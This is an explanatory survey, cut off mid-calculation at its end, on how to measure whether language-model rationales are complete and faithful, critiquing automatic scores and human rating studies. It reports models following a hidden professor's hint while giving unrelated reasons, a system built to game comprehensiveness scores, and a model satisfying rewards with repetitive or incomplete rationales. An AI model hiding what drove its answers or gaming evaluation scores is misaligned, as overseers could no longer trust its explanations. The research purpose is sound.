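# Measuring whether a model's rationale is complete and faithful when no automatic metric exists

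## What it means for a rationale to be complete or faithful

A rationale is a few sentences in which a language model gives reasons for its answer. People use rationales to decide whether to trust an answer or to trace a model's mistakes. A rationale is incomplete if it leaves out something that matters, and unfaithful if it gives a wrong picture of how the model reached its answer. No accepted automatic score detects either fault. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained small models to write better rationales and scored the results automatically on several qualities, but not on completeness. The completeness metrics they knew of require a gold rationale, which is a reference written by a human. Gold rationales are scarce, and comparison with one gives no credit to a rationale that reaches the same answer by a different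 route.

### Kinds of rationale

Earlier work concentrated on extractive rationales, which contain only words from the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 explanation datasets, gives the example of a film review. Highlighting "extraordinarily horrendous" is enough to support the label "negative". But the reviewer also refuses to "waste any more words on it", so someone who saw only the unhighlighted text could still tell that the review was negative. A highlight that covers both phrases is comprehensive, meaning that it includes all the evidence for the label, not just enough to support it.

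In a free-text rationale, the model writes its own sentences and can include facts that are not in the input. Another example in the survey pairs a sentence about a dog running on a race track with a sentence about the same dog running around his yard. The two contradict each other, and the free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A highlight could not supply that fact because neither sentence contains it.

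Free-text rationales also differ in when the model writes them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the possible orders in symbols. With x for the input, ŷ for the answer, z for the rationale, and "~" read as "sampled from", the two basic ones are:

- answer first: ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), then z ~ p(z | x, ŷ)
- rationale first: z ~ p(z | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, z)

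A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, so it follows the rationale-first order. A rationale written in this order can cause the answer, but nothing guarantees that it does. The input x still appears in the last term, so the model can use the whole question when it answers and may answer from that regardless of the rationale. In the answer-first order, the rationale cannot have caused the answer because it was written afterward, and at best it correctly describes the cause.

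### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to human readers, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's answer. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, if developers train a separate text generator on explanations written by people and attach it to a model, the generator's output will sound sensible, but nothing will tie it to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination in a courtroom, where a judge might read it beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake it for the model's grounds.

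A useful rationale is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent which words the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading a rationale. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies what it explains and nearly all would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

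Papers define these terms differently. Ramnath and colleagues use "plausibility" to mean that a rationale makes sense on its own ("Cows can fly" does not), which is narrower than convincing a reader that the answer is right.

### A question about the sun

OpenBookQA is a set of about 6,000 multiple-choice science questions with four options each. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) designed it so that a solver has to combine an elementary science fact with everyday knowledge. To answer the question in their paper's title, *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, a solver needs to know that metals conduct electricity, which is the science fact, and that a suit of armor is made of metal, which is everyday knowledge.

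One OpenBookQA question begins "Our only star provides us with energy that is", and the options are (a) temporary, (b) inferior, (c) expensive and (d) reusable. Ramnath and colleagues print a response in which OpenAI's GPT-3 first wrote the rationale "The energy from the sun is renewable and reusable" and then answered (d), which is correct.

The question is about our only star and the rationale is about the sun, and nothing in the text connects them. Adults supply the link without noticing, but OpenBookQA is meant to test such links. Mihaylov and colleagues describe the core science fact as only a partial explanation, and found that the questions they sampled needed an average of 1.16 additional facts. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) includes a sample rating that penalizes the same kind of gap. In the argument about the suit of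 armor, both premises score 5 for factuality and 5 for relevance, but the inference as a whole scores only 3 for completeness because no premise states that the armor is made of metal.

The word "reusable" is also a weak point. It repeats option (d), so the only independent support in GPT-3's sentence is "renewable", which means something different. The sun keeps supplying light, but a solar panel cannot reuse the light it has absorbed. A strict reader would want a step connecting "renewable" to "reusable", or would object to the question.

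The rationale doesn't address the three rejected options. A rationale with refutation completeness would give a reason against each. "Temporary" is easy to reject because The NEED Project's *Solar* (2025), a text for elementary schools, says the sun will produce energy for a very long time. "Expensive" is harder. The same text calls solar energy free, while National Geographic says that sunlight is free but that the cost of collecting, converting and storing solar power is very high. Rejecting (c) therefore requires distinguishing the energy from the equipment. No fact can settle whether solar energy is "inferior" until someone names what to compare it with.

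All these gaps concern evidential completeness, which is whether the rationale contains everything a reader needs to see that the answer is justified. Anyone who knows some elementary science can judge this by comparing the rationale with the question and the facts of the world, without knowing anything about GPT-3. Readers will reach different verdicts, though, because a child may need the sentence about our only star and an astronomer does not.

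### The same words with a different cause

Suppose the prompt had also contained the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (d)", that the model would have picked (a) without it, and that the rationale came out word for word the same. This scenario is realistic. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added a similar professor's opinion to exam questions and found that models sometimes switched to the professor's option. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did the same with OpenBookQA itself, always having the professor favor an option other than the model's original choice.

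The rationale still teaches the science as well as before, but it is now wrong about why the model chose (d). A reader would conclude that the model chose (d) because solar energy is renewable, and would expect the same choice with no professor in the prompt. The rationale lacks causal completeness, which requires it to mention every factor that substantially influenced the model's answer. Judging causal completeness requires information about the model, which an encyclopedia can't provide.

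The distinction between the two standards is older than language models. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) separates a justification, which gives grounds for thinking a decision is good, from an explanation of how the decision was made. *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016) gives an example from a system that recognizes birds. "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes" is a justification, while an introspective explanation would cite the high activation of a particular filter in the network. The system generates justifications because people who don't know computer vision may find them more useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a related distinction for people, between normative reasons, which count in favor of an action as an impartial and well-informed observer would see it, and motivating reasons, which guide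 the person acting.

Completeness and faithfulness are separate standards, so rationales for the sun question can combine them in several ways. In the table, "full argument" means identifying our only star as the sun, explaining why its energy fits (d), and giving a sound reason against each of the other options.

| Rationale for (d) | What decided the answer | Evidentially complete | Causally complete | Faithful |
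|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's sentence | solar energy being renewable | no | yes | yes |
| GPT-3's sentence | the professor's opinion | no | no | no |
| Full argument | the professor's opinion | yes | no | no |
| "A professor favors (d)" | the professor's opinion | no | yes | yes |
| Full argument, plus a remark that the professor's opinion made no difference | the professor's opinion | yes | yes, read literally | no |

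The worrying case is a rationale that gives the full argument when the model actually chose (d) because of the professor. A teacher would give it full marks, but someone auditing the model would not learn that it defers to professors, including mistaken ones. A rationale that cites only the professor accurately describes the model but gives a poor reason to believe (d). An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a similar case in a person, Galahad, who is doing something pointless because of false beliefs and crazy desires. His reasons explain what he is doing but don't justify it.

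The last row shows why causal completeness does not guarantee faithfulness. The rationale mentions the professor, so it omits nothing important, but it gets the professor's role wrong. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a chain of thought may also mention a cue only when comparing it with an answer the model has already reached. A search for the cue's wording would then wrongly count the cue as an influence on the answer.

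### Soundness, and whether an omission is a falsehood

Two terms from earlier work on recommender systems capture this. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed "soundness" and "completeness" from formal logic, where a deductive system is sound if everything it proves is true and complete if it can prove every truth. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system ("the whole truth"). It becomes less sound if it describes a complicated recommender by a simpler set of rules, and less complete if it describes only some of the recommender's workings. Both terms refer to the system, so completeness here corresponds to causal completeness, and the scheme doesn't cover evidential completeness.

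Kulesza and colleagues also checked whether users notice the difference between soundness and completeness. They gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations that varied in both, then asked them to rate each quality. The two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People who saw highly complete but unsound explanations rated them as slightly more sound than complete, the opposite of what they were shown. With about four people per version, this is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that readers make the distinction unprompted.

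Researchers disagree on what "complete" and "faithful" mean. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that some of the literature uses "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness. Much of the work on chains of thought counts omission as unfaithfulness. *Thought Branches* (2025), for instance, describes unfaithful chains of thought as ones that omit causally relevant information. Zaman and Srivastava argue instead that a missing cue may show only that the account is incomplete, because a model's computation is spread across a large network and any paragraph about it has to compress and select.

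Their objection has some merit, because the professor's opinion could have determined the answer in more than one way. It may have done so directly, in which case the sentence about renewable energy had no effect. Or it may have led the model to write about renewable energy, and that sentence then led the model to choose (d). In the second case, the rationale helped cause the answer and omits only what prompted it. Zaman and Srivastava report evidence that this happens, finding that chains of thought that never mention a hint can still carry part of its effect on the answer.

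Even so, calling a rationale "merely incomplete" seems too lenient when the factor it omits was decisive. However the professor's influence worked, the model would have answered (a) without it, but the rationale leads its reader to expect (d) even then. Omitting a decisive cause makes a rationale both causally incomplete and unfaithful, and more unfaithful if the stated reason had no effect. Omitting a slight influence, such as a tiny preference for whichever option comes last, need not count as either failure.

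Some of the dispute is about what a rationale is supposed to show. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete", citing systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second predicts the label from those words alone. Researchers had called the selected words a faithful explanation by construction, since the predictor sees nothing else. But the selecting component could choose a label itself and encode it in the positions of the words, regardless of their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this by training another classifier on the positions alone. For one system, on film reviews with two possible labels, it predicted the system's decision 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This does not prove that the predictor used the positions, but it does mean that a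 predictor can see only the selected words and still not base its decision on what they mean.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone testing the faithfulness of extractive rationales, or of methods that score the importance of each input feature, must first establish what the explanation implies about the model. The same is true of free-text rationales. GPT-3's sentence about the sun could mean that renewability was one influence on the model's answer, which might be true even with the professor in the prompt. It could also mean that renewability decided the answer, and a reader who has only the sentence and the answer will probably take it that way.

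## Why existing automatic scores measure neither property

An automatic score rates a rationale numerically without a human reader, so researchers can run it on thousands of answers or train a model to raise it. Some scores compare the rationale with a human-written one. Others delete words from the input and record how the model's confidence changes, or check whether a second model predicts the answer better when given the rationale. For free-text rationales, none of these scores measures whether the rationale includes all the necessary evidence or whether the stated reasons produced the answer.

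### Overlap with a gold rationale

The simplest scores count the words or phrases that a rationale shares with a gold rationale. For free-text rationales, researchers mostly used BLEU, a phrase-matching score from machine translation. For extractive rationales, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had highlighted the evidence. It divides the number of words shared by the model's highlight and the human one by the number that appear in either, and counts anything above 0.5 as a match.

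Counting shared words is a poor way to compare what two sentences mean. Suppose the gold rationale for the sun question were GPT-3's sentence, "The energy from the sun is renewable and reusable." The sentence "The energy from the sun is neither renewable nor reusable" repeats eight of its nine words and contradicts it. Another rationale might rule out (a) and (c) because sunshine costs nothing and will last for billions of years. It would share very few words with the gold rationale, but it would address rejected options that GPT-3's sentence leaves out.

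*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) leaves BLEU out of its results partly because one question can have many valid rationales. The reference rationales can also be bad. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that in one version of CoS-E, a collection of human explanations for commonsense multiple-choice questions, about 20% of the explanations came from a small set of duplicates unrelated to the question.

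Overlap is even less suited to measuring faithfulness, because a gold rationale argues for the correct answer. Hase and colleagues point out that if the correct answer is A and the model picks B, its explanation gets a higher BLEU score by supporting A. An explanation that accurately described why the model picked B would score badly.

The same thing happens with images. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, took a simple handwritten-digit classifier whose workings they could read directly and gave the top left pixel the largest weight for every digit. The pixel raised all ten digits' scores equally, so it never changed which digit won, and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The explanation still reported the weights correctly, but its score for pointing at the part of the image that people had marked fell from 100% to 0%. One could argue that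 a good explanation should ignore such a pixel. Even so, the score fell because the classifier had changed, while the explanation remained accurate.

### Deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung and colleagues wanted to know whether a highlight had influenced the model, so they also proposed two scores that involve running the model again. Write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that model m gives to its predicted class j on input x, r for the highlighted words, and x∖r for the input without them. Then:

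- comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ
- sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the first formula with the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model is 70% confident that the review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the model were 65% confident with only the highlighted words, sufficiency would be 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, with this formula, low sufficiency. Some later papers flip the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

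Among automatic scores, comprehensiveness comes closest to measuring causal completeness. If a highlight leaves out an influential phrase, that phrase remains after the highlighted words are deleted and should keep the model's confidence up. Comprehensiveness also measures something different from agreement with people. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared highlights from attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how it combines words, with highlights from LIME, a method that tests altered versions of the input. The attention highlights matched human highlights better (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but deleting LIME's highlights lowered the model's confidence more (0.187 against 0.129). DeYoung and colleagues presented both formulas as a starting point and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

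In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested human highlights on these scores, using six datasets and four kinds of model. Both scores run from 0 to 1 here, and higher is better. The human highlights often scored badly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model, their comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. Four cases from the paper show what can go wrong.

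| Text | Human highlight | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encyclopedia entry, with a claim about the year an album came out | omits the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| A comment containing two personal attacks | covers one attack | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| A man "sits" on a couch, with a claim that he is "laying" on it | covers the two conflicting verbs | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| A harmless comment, which the model labels as no attack | empty | 0.971 | 0.0 |

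In the first two cases the annotators missed something, and the scores reflect it. The third highlight contains enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the model had not learned that "sits" conflicts with "laying", so it could not use the two words alone. In the fourth case, the model predicts "no attack" by default, even when it receives no text, so an empty highlight scores as almost perfectly sufficient.

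Carton and colleagues proposed correcting for such defaults by comparing each score with what the model does on an empty input. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies this correction to highlights in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The corrected scores still depend on the model. Carton and colleagues found that both scores could keep changing during training after accuracy had settled, and that human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models on five of the six datasets. A low score may therefore reflect a gap in the highlight or a quirk of the model.

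A review with its key words cut out also no longer looks like a review, and Hsia and colleagues exploited this. They trained a detector to recognize whether a text was intact, a highlight on its own, or the remainder after deletion. On intact texts, their system returned the original model's prediction. On remainders, it set the confidence in the predicted label to zero. For attention-based highlights on film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the system's accuracy and its highlights stayed the same. Even randomly chosen highlights reached 0.65, while the best real method scored 0.38 without the manipulation. The manipulation was deliberate, and ordinary models may do nothing like it, but it shows that a model can get an excellent score because of how it handles cut-up texts that it would never receive in normal use.

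### Why deletion does not carry over to free text

Shanklin and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as a test in which the rationale determines how the input is altered, because the evaluator removes the highlighted words. An evaluator can't do this with GPT-3's sentence about the sun, because the question never mentions renewable energy. Deleting "our only star" from the question would show how much the model depends on those words, but the rationale contains no claim about them. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extends both scores to written explanations in tasks that combine images and text. Any such extension needs a rule for matching sentences to parts of the input, but sentences that state background knowledge don't match any part of it.

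Sufficiency is easier to adapt, since an evaluator can hide the question and supply only the rationale and the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with human explanations. In one example, the question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This makes sense as an addition to the question, but without the question a reader can't tell what the options are answers to.

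On one version of CoS-E, a model answered 68.63% of questions correctly from the human explanation and the options, and 80.84% when it also had the question. On another version, the figures were 84.84% and 90.42%. The gap was only about one point on e-SNLI, a set of explanations for pairs of sentences (97.67% against 98.72%), probably because its annotators were told to write self-contained explanations. So a low score can simply mean that the writer didn't repeat the question. An explanation can also score high just by repeating an option. GPT-3's sentence repeats option (d), so it would probably do well on the sun question.

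### Predicting the answer from the rationale

Another family of scores leaves the input intact and measures how strongly the rationale is associated with an answer. The version that Ramnath and colleagues call consistency, which they adapted from Wiegreffe and colleagues, is:

consistency = P(answer | question, rationale) − P(answer | question)

Here "answer" means the correct answer. The two probabilities come from separate evaluator models, one trained to answer with rationales and the other without them. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

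A rationale that merely restates the answer, such as "The energy from our only star is reusable," can score close to the maximum on consistency because it reveals which option to pick. Suppose the evaluator gives (d) a probability of 0.40 from the question alone and 0.95 with this sentence. Consistency is then 0.55, while a rationale that identified the star, explained the energy and refuted every other option could score at most 0.60.

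In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) based their study of such scores on this property. They reasoned that nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself, so a working score should be highest when the "rationale" is just the model's answer. They tested existing scores against this and other standards, and none passed them all. Some scores use a simulator, an observer (here another language model) that tries to predict the first model's answers. On e-SNLI, giving the simulator the model's answer improved its predictions by only about 9 percentage points if it had ordinary pretraining, compared with about 55 if it was trained from scratch. The pretrained simulator had so much knowledge of its own that the score measured little about the rationale. Chan and colleagues also concluded more broadly that a score that a bare answer can maximize cannot capture faithfulness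 or plausibility by itself, because a bare answer reveals very little about how a model reasoned.

Consistency could not detect unfaithfulness even with a perfect evaluator, because it depends only on the question, the rationale and the correct answer. GPT-3's sentence gets the same score whether the model chose (d) for the stated reason or because it tends to pick the last option. If the model wrongly chooses (a) and accurately explains why, the explanation will probably lower the evaluator's confidence in (d) and so receive a negative score. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe an association between answer and rationale only as necessary for faithfulness, not as sufficient.

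### Adjusting for leaked answers

Hase and colleagues tried to separate how well a rationale explains an answer from how much it reveals that answer. They started from simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read the rationale can predict the model's answers. Their observer was a small language model trained on the answers given by the model being explained, including its mistakes, so a faithful rationale for a wrong answer can score well.

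A rationale "leaks" if the observer can name the answer from the rationale alone. Most human explanations do this, about 85% of those in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI by Hase and colleagues' estimate, so they did not treat a leak as a fault. They sorted the rationales into a leaking group and a non-leaking group and calculated the improvement in each:

- LASₖ = the average, over group k, of 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]
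- LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. The model's answer is ŷ, the question is x and the rationale is e. The expression 1[ŷ | x, e] equals 1 if the observer predicts ŷ correctly from x and e, and 0 otherwise. Group 0 contains the rationales that don't leak and group 1 those that do.

Suppose 90 out of 100 rationales leak the answer and raise the observer's accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the other 10 don't leak it and lower accuracy by 10 points. The plain average is a gain of 17 points. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so the larger group doesn't dominate and the score is 5 points.

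The adjustment applies to the score of a collection of rationales but does little to correct the score of any single one. "The energy from our only star is reusable" goes into the leaking group. If the observer would have missed (d) from the question alone, the sentence still scores +1, the maximum. If the observer would have guessed (d) anyway, it scores 0, as would even the best explanation.

Hase and colleagues tested LAS against human judgment. Three of them took the observer's role for 600 examples, and their scores for individual rationales had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the automatic scores (1 would mean identical ordering). Their judgments of whether a rationale leaked the answer agreed better with the automatic ones, at 0.53. The team also asked crowd workers to rate the quality of explanations on a five-point scale. LAS did not match these ratings well, and the best predictor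 of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. BLEU did not correlate with LAS.

LAS is a better attempt than consistency at measuring faithfulness, because it concerns the model's own answers. But the observer predicts the answer to the same question the rationale was written for, so it can succeed by copying the answer from the rationale without learning what would make the model answer differently. A later measure, normalized simulatability gain, tests predictions about the model's answers to other questions.

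### Measuring new information

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, went after restatements directly. For each question they build a vacuous rationale b by combining the question and the answer into one statement. For the sun question, b would be "Our only star provides us with energy that is reusable." They train one evaluator, g′, to predict the answer from b, and another, g, to predict it from b together with the actual rationale r. For answer y, the score is:

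REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

If r only repeats b, the two probabilities should be about equal and REV should be close to zero. If r raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, REV is log 2, or about 0.69. A negative score means r lowers the probability of the answer.

REV works better on restatements. On ECQA, a dataset of more careful explanations for commonsense questions, REV gave vacuous rationales low scores, while LAS and a version of consistency that counts correct predictions gave them high scores. Chen and colleagues also asked crowd workers whether 230 sets of explanations justified their answers and how much information the explanations added. The workers rated rationales that a model wrote after its answer above those it wrote before answering. REV ranked the two kinds in the same order, and the other two scores ranked them in the opposite order.

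But a rationale can add new information and still be incomplete. GPT-3's rationale omits the fact that our only star is the sun. An evaluator that already has this information will give (d) the same probability with or without the missing sentence, so adding it would barely raise the score. The score depends on what information the evaluator lacks, which is different from what a child reading the rationale lacks. Refutations have a similar problem, because once an evaluator gives (d) a probability near 1, a good reason against (b) can hardly raise it. The same limits apply to consistency and, in a cruder form, to LAS, which counts each prediction only as right or wrong.

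REV also doesn't measure whether a rationale is true. Chen and colleagues scored chains of thought from GPT-3 and from LaMDA, a Google language model, on commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99. LaMDA scored slightly higher because its reasoning supported its answers, whether or not they were correct. Chen and colleagues list both limitations and recommend using REV alongside accuracy. REV doesn't measure faithfulness either, because g and g′ are separate models and the model that wrote the rationale plays no part in the calculation.

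### What happened when a model trained on the scores

The clearest test of a score is to train a model to raise it and then read what the model writes. Ramnath and colleagues did this with a method called MARIO, using T5-Large, a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They first had GPT-3 write five rationales for each training question, then trained T5-Large to imitate those that led to correct answers. T5-Large then wrote its own rationales, which the researchers sorted into bins by score, and they put a marker for the bin in front of each one. After training on the marked text, the model could write its highest-scoring rationales when given the marker for the top bin.

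The rewards were scores for consistency, plausibility, diversity and whether the final answer was right. The plausibility score came from VERA, a model that rates from 0 to 1 how well a statement fits with common sense. The diversity score measures repetition. It divides the number of different word sequences by the total number, separately for sequences of two, three and four words, and multiplies the three fractions.

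To check whether the rationales had improved, Ramnath and colleagues showed crowd workers a question, its correct answer and two rationales, one from MARIO and one from a model that had only learned to imitate GPT-3. Three workers judged each pair. The last column gives the share of questions for which most of the workers found only MARIO's rationale acceptable. The other columns give the automatic scores before and after MARIO's training.

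| Dataset | Plausibility | Consistency | Preferred only MARIO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.33 → 0.39 | −0.02 → 0.04 | 83.15% |
| QuaRel | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.18 → 0.19 | 75.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.05 → 0.09 | 71.49% |
| NumerSense | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 67.44% |
| QASC | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 66.6% |

People clearly preferred MARIO's rationales, so rewards like these can be useful in training, but they are less useful as measurements. On QASC, a set of science questions, consistency did not change to two decimal places, yet people preferred MARIO's rationales in two thirds of the comparisons. On OpenBookQA, Ramnath and colleagues compared MARIO with a model whose training had selected only for correct answers. The automatic scores were nearly identical, but workers preferred MARIO's rationales for 69.65% of questions and the other model's for 22.88%. The scores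 barely reflected whatever the workers were responding to. Nobody asked the workers whether a step was missing, so their preference doesn't show that the rationales were complete.

Ramnath and colleagues had no reliable automatic score for either factual accuracy or completeness, but they tried to reward accuracy on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions often depend on facts about history or nature. A dedicated fact checker was too slow for training because every score required a call to a web service. They instead asked a larger language model whether each rationale was factually correct and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the reward.

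The small model began to repeat itself. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." Both sentences are true, but neither is about swimming. The researchers then added the diversity reward. Ignoring punctuation, this rationale has 6 different two-word sequences out of 11, 6 three-word sequences out of 10 and 6 four-word sequences out of 9, so its diversity is 6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9, or about 0.22. Deleting the second sentence would raise the diversity to 1 without adding any facts.

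With both rewards, the model wrote incomplete rationales. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it explained only that hypothermia is a condition in which the body can't produce enough heat. That is roughly true and repeats nothing, but it omits the fact that Venus is hot. A person would notice the omission immediately, but neither reward could detect it because one assessed whether the rationale's statements were true and the other assessed its wording.

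This evidence is anecdotal. Ramnath and colleagues describe the factuality reward as weak, print one example of each failure and don't report how often the failures occurred. They also found repetitive rationales from a larger model that had not gone through this training. Still, the examples show how a model can satisfy a reward for truth by saying less. Adding a reward for completeness would be the obvious remedy, but none exists.

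### Scores from 2025 and 2026

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no validated automatic score for the completeness of free-text rationales. Recent papers instead ask raters to judge completeness. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) includes it in a list of attributes, with the question "Does it explain all necessary steps/evidence?" This is hard to answer mainly because the rater must first decide what is necessary.

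*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) defines completeness more specifically, as the presence of the information and steps that a particular medical case requires, and scores it from 1 to 5. A response gets 1 if it leaves out several critical components, such as a diagnosis that a doctor must not miss or a finding that decides the case. The rubric credits a different line of reasoning if it covers the same required decisions or offers a defensible equivalent, which avoids the main fault of comparison with a gold rationale. A clinician or a language model acting as judge still has to identify what the case requires and apply the scale.

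Faithfulness has more candidate scores, but they don't agree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) ranks models' explanations of their own answers with two recent faithfulness scores, then uses the top-ranked explanations as examples in prompts. The two scores could disagree substantially, and the choice between them affected which explanations the researchers selected and how much those explanations helped. If two scores rank the same explanations very differently, at least one is a poor measure of faithfulness.

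### What a valid score would need

To measure evidential completeness, an evaluator needs a list of the required evidence. A strict list for the sun question might have six items: our only star is the sun, the sun's energy is renewable, renewable energy counts as reusable here, and a reason against each of (a), (b) and (c). GPT-3's sentence supplies only the second. The score could simply be the fraction of items that the rationale covers. Writing the list is harder, because it has to suit a particular reader and allow for other arguments that reach (d).

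Measuring causal completeness and faithfulness requires evidence about what causes the model's answers, either from experiments on the model or from examining its internal workings. Suppose an evaluator runs the sun question with and without the professor's opinion and finds that including the opinion raises the probability of (d) from 0.2 to 0.9. The opinion is then a substantial cause, and a rationale that omits it is causally incomplete. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency go part of the way, since computing them involves running the model on changed inputs, but those changes are based only on what the rationale contains. If the model stays confident after the highlighted words are removed, something else may be influencing it, and the score doesn't identify it. To find an omitted cause, an evaluator has to change things that the rationale leaves out.

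## What human raters can check, and how they score completeness

When no valid automatic score exists, researchers ask people to read and rate rationales. People can judge evidential completeness, but they often agree only weakly on whether a rationale contains enough information, and some study designs don't show them what they need to judge this.

### How a rating study works

For *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) collected ratings of 250 explanations from each of five sources. Two sources were GPT-3's explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and for SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The other three were collections written by people: CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI, which explains the SNLI pairs. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated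 each explanation.

A rater first sees the explanation alone and answers two questions:

1. How factual is it? (generally false, partially true, generally true, or more information needed)
2. Is it grammatical? (yes or no)

The rater then sees the question and its correct answer, and continues:

3. Does the explanation add anything that the question and answer don't already state? (yes or no)
4. Is the new information relevant to justifying the answer? (yes or no)
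5. Is the amount of information right for justifying the answer? ("not enough", "enough" or "too much")
6. Is the explanation acceptable? (yes or no, asked in a separate round)

Question 5 measures completeness, but the instructions don't specify a reader. Suppose a rater gets GPT-3's sentence from the earlier example, "The energy from the sun is renewable and reusable." The sentence is grammatical, most people would call it generally true, and it adds the word "renewable", which is relevant to (d). For question 5, an adult who automatically reads "our only star" as the sun will probably choose "enough", while someone imagining a child as the reader might choose "not enough".

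Raters reached question 5 only if they had answered yes to questions 3 and 4, so a rationale that merely restates the answer gets no completeness rating rather than the worst one. Of the 3,750 judgments, 1,761 include an answer to question 5. In CoS-E, the weakest collection, only 78 of the 250 explanations received any rating for the amount of information, so its average covers only the better explanations.

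Wiegreffe and colleagues also hid the incorrect options and told raters to treat the given answer as correct even if they disagreed. They did this because, when they tried rating explanations themselves, they struggled to be fair to an explanation if they disagreed with the answer or thought that two options were correct. But a rater who can't see the rejected options can't tell whether the rationale refutes them, so this design cannot measure refutation completeness.

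Workers first had to pass an exam. The researchers compared the first 17 candidates' answers with their own and set the passing score at the median, 11 out of 18; scores ranged from 5 to 14. A qualified rater could disagree with the researchers on 7 of the 18 questions, which suggests that the questions are hard even with instructions and examples. The researchers also discarded ratings from workers who were unreasonably fast or whose removal substantially improved agreement, and had other people redo the work. This is a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but it also excludes some honest disagreement, which probably raised the published agreement.

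The last step is to combine the three ratings. A researcher can average them, take the majority or require unanimity, and the choice can greatly affect the result. When Wiegreffe and colleagues required all three raters to accept an explanation, 46.3% of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations passed, compared with 77.9% when they required at least two.

### Calculating agreement

If two raters agree on 75% of rationales, that may mean little, because people who mostly answer "yes" will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

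κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each judge whether 100 rationales contain enough information. Both answer yes for 60 and no for 15. Only the first rater answers yes for 15, and only the second for the remaining 10.

- They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 rationales, so observed agreement is 0.75.
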